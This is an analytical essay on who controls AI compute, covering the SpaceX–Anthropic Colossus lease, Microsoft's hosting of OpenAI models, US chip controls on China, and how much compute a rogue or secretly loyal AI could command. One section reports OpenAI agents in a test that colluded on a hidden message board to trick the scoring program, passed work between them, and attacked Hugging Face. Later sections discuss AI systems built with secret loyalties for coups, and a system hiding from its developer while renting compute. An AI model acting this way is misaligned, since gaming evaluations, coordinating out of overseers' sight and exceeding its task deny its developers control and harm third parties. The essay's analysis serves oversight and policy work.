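In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic, while SpaceX's own AI lab kept running on Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The rental covered about 325,000 chips, including part of Colossus 2, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Colossus 1 alone had about 300,000 H100e, or roughly 2% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. The rental moved that 2% from SpaceX's share to Anthropic's, although the chips' ownership did not change.

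Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble with slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Anthropic wanted the chips for its subscribers, whose requests are small jobs that don't need a fast link to another site, so the hardware was more useful to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

Anthropic's control of the chips depends on how soon SpaceX can take them back. Anthropic originally agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk then described it as a 180-day lease and said the short term had been SpaceX's idea. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes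 him as saying "we might need it back at some point".

The companies later agreed on longer terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what each had filed:

| Filing | Earliest notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, June 2026 | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October 2026 (two agreements) | January and March 2027 | Early April and late May 2027 |

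At the start of December 2026, Anthropic could therefore count on the chips for another four to six months. It would keep them through a contest that lasted a few weeks, but in one that lasted two years, SpaceX could take them back and use them against Anthropic.

Musk also wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) points out that the press release contained no such clause. Even without one, a company that runs the data center could presumably cut off its tenant, break the contract and pay damages later. The contest might be over before a court settled the matter.

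Anthropic's main protection against SpaceX reclaiming the chips Anthropic uses is the money it pays. Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that one customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. That comes to about $5 billion. Musk also claims that Anthropic will probably want another 10 gigawatts, though IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that Anthropic hasn't announced such an order. SpaceX would give up a third of its revenue by reclaiming the chips, so it has a good reason not to, unless it comes to believe that the chips would decide which company wins.

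### OpenAI's models at Microsoft

When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, OpenAI gets part of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips, according to Epoch AI.

| | Colossus 1 | OpenAI's models at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the hardware for its own business | Anthropic, as the tenant | Microsoft |
| Who developed the model | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who can move the chips to research | Anthropic, during the lease | Microsoft |
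| Who sets the tasks | Anthropic and its customers | Microsoft's customers |

If OpenAI discovered a dangerous fault in one of its models, it could stop its own copies immediately, but would presumably have to ask Microsoft to stop the rest. OpenAI still has one kind of influence over Microsoft's copies, because it trained the model, and the model keeps the behavior it learned in training no matter whose chips it runs on.

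### Gaining power by withholding chips

A company or country can gain power over a rival without getting a single extra chip if it can keep chips away from that rival. Suppose two rivals have 12 units of compute each. One of them can get a 1.5-fold lead by adding 6 units to its own 12, or by having 4 units withheld from the other, which leaves it with 8. Starting from equality, a k-fold lead requires:

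extra compute of one's own = k − 1

part of the rival's compute to withhold = 1 − 1/k

| Lead wanted | Extra compute of one's own | Part of the rival's compute to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 50% | 33% |
| 2-fold | 100% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 900% | 90% |

Withholding chips from a rival always takes fewer chips than buying more, and far fewer for large leads. But it works only for someone who controls the rival's supply, and only against that rival. The withheld chips usually go to another user, who may also be a competitor. If a leader with 12% of the world's compute gets chips withheld from one competitor and a second competitor rents them, the leader still has 12%.

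The target of an embargo may also retaliate. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months after the American oil embargo of 1941, which IAPS uses to show that a strategic resource can be controlled.

### American controls on chips for China

The United States has withheld some advanced AI chips from China since October 2022, but never all of them. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets companies apply for licences to sell certain chips there. Sales of each chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of that chip's sales to American customers, and the buyers have to screen out unauthorised remote users.

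The controls also depend on who will use the chips. In guidance from May, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or parent company is in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The guidance still left Chinese companies free to rent chips owned by others. When a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, Malaysia has power over the building, the United States over the supply of chips and China over the developer.

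On 16 November the American government moved to restrict such rentals. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless an American company runs the data centre.
- Foreign data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may be unable to buy more American chips.
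- Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

The controls' effect on China's computing capacity is hard to determine because nobody has measured how much China would have without them. The estimates of China's share, 15% in May 2025 and 10% in October 2026, measure different things, so they don't show that its share fell. IAPS attributes the American lead largely to the huge cost of data centres, and only partly to the controls.

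Figures by location also leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If the other three-quarters in the 2026 estimate is the 10% of the world's compute located in China, Chinese companies can use about 13% in total. Ending all remote access would then raise the American advantage over China from about 5.4-fold to 7.2-fold.

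The strongest argument that the controls fail is that enough chips get through. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it wouldn't enforce a Biden-era rule limiting exports to most of the world, but didn't replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow them to buy. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought an estimated 660,000 H100 equivalents into China, by itself enough computing power for about 40 training runs like GPT-5's at once.

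Enforcement also depends on a divided government. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to AsiaOne, the US treasury secretary said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Megaspeed says it follows all the rules. The exemption for retailers and social media could become another gap, because ByteDance and Alibaba are in those businesses and also develop AI models, and the same chips can often do both jobs.

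This argument is convincing about training, because no realistic control will stop Chinese companies from building good models. It is less convincing about running them. Serving a whole economy takes far more chips than smugglers have supplied, and each chip that Chinese companies can't get reduces the number of copies they can run. China can also withhold materials that the United States buys. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump*, China threatened countermeasures over the new rules, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November.

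### When copies count as one actor

The number of chips running a model is a poor measure of its power if the copies don't work together. Two copies of Claude doing different companies' accounts have the same parameters, but neither has information about the other's work. Copies act as one when they share an aim, can exchange information and have some way to decide who does what. A company's employees are a single actor in the same sense, even though their brains differ.

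In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents began to act this way without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

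Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, which gave them a common aim of tricking the program that scored the test. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

The agents were surprisingly well organised. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when the agent that set up the board ran low on computing budget, it passed its work to a successor that had more. The successor gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of those assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the group.

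Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and were still there during it, quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. That rate may not hold for all copies, because these agents had already spent hours on a board full of plans for cheating. The 1,200 were at most about 6% of all the agents in the test, and most of the others may never have found the board. The counts are approximate, because Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents do much of the analysis. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

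The agents duplicated work and sometimes got into conflicts, and they hadn't found a general way to trick the scoring program by the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. They could organise themselves, but only while OpenAI kept providing compute. When many of their runs ended on 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply.

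Several different models took part, so a group can act as one even if its members aren't copies of the same model. The group can also be small. At roughly one H100e each, 700 agents would use about 0.004% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025.

### People who use AI to seize power

AI agents that obey the wrong person could be as dangerous as agents that disobey their developer. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. According to the paper, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, none of whom would need to own any chips.

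Forethought describes three ways in which AI could help them, and each changes how much compute counts as theirs.

Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone plotting to seize power today has to win over many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. If AI did the work, the plotter would need only the authority to direct the chips, which a head of state might be able to get by law. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a president whose orders the data-centre owners obeyed could direct several times as much as any AI developer.

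The head of an AI project could also build systems with secret loyalties. These systems would work normally for customers until the project head needed them. Copies running on Microsoft's chips or in an army's robots could then serve the project head without Microsoft or the army knowing. This would give the project head much more compute than the developer's own chips provide.

A small group might instead keep the most capable AI to itself. Everyone else would then have to run weaker models on their chips, even though the group would have no more chips than before. To carry out a coup, the group would only have to overcome its own country's government and armed forces, which may have very little AI compute, so the group's share of the world's compute is a poor guide to its chances.

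### What a system could pay for

A system that acts against its developer can't count on keeping the developer's chips. If it had to rent its own, its money would limit how many it could get. One H100e rents for about $17,000 a year, but how much such a system could earn is unknown.

| Spending per year | H100e rented | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 59 | 0.0004% |
| $100 million | 5,900 | 0.04% |
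| $1 billion | 59,000 | 0.4% |
| $30 billion | 1.76 million | 11% |

An AI system hiding from its developer would need about $30 billion a year to rent as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even $1 billion a year, an extraordinary sum for such a system, would rent less than half a percent of the world total. The same money would rent a smaller share in late 2026, because the world's stock of compute has grown and rental prices have risen. With so little compute, the system would need either a very large productivity advantage or a task that needs few chips.

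### From the developer's share to the system's

At the end of 2025, OpenAI could direct about 11% of the world's operating compute. How much of this compute a single OpenAI system controlled depends on which copies were working towards the same end. The table assumes that one model did all of OpenAI's AI work, and relies on Dean's guess that a leading developer used 3% of its compute in 2025 to run AI researchers.

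| Copies working towards one end | H100e | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| Those doing OpenAI's own research | 52,000 | 0.3% |
| Those serving OpenAI's customers as well | 920,000 | 6% |
| Microsoft's copies as well | 1.3 million | 8% |
| All of these, after OpenAI gives the system the rest of its chips | 2.1 million | 13% |

In ordinary use, the top row is the most realistic, because customers' copies do whatever the customers ask. OpenAI's 11% is then more than 30 times the share the system controls. But OpenAI could close most of that gap in days by cutting off its customers, so 11% is a fair measure of what the company could do with the system. The figure is too low only if copies on other companies' chips also work towards the same goal, either because of a secret loyalty or because they coordinate on their own. Even then, Microsoft's copies would add only about two percentage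 points.

An open-weight model could spread much further beyond its developer's share of compute, but its copies would have thousands of unconnected owners. To act together, the copies would first have to find one another, as OpenAI's agents did inside a single company's systems.
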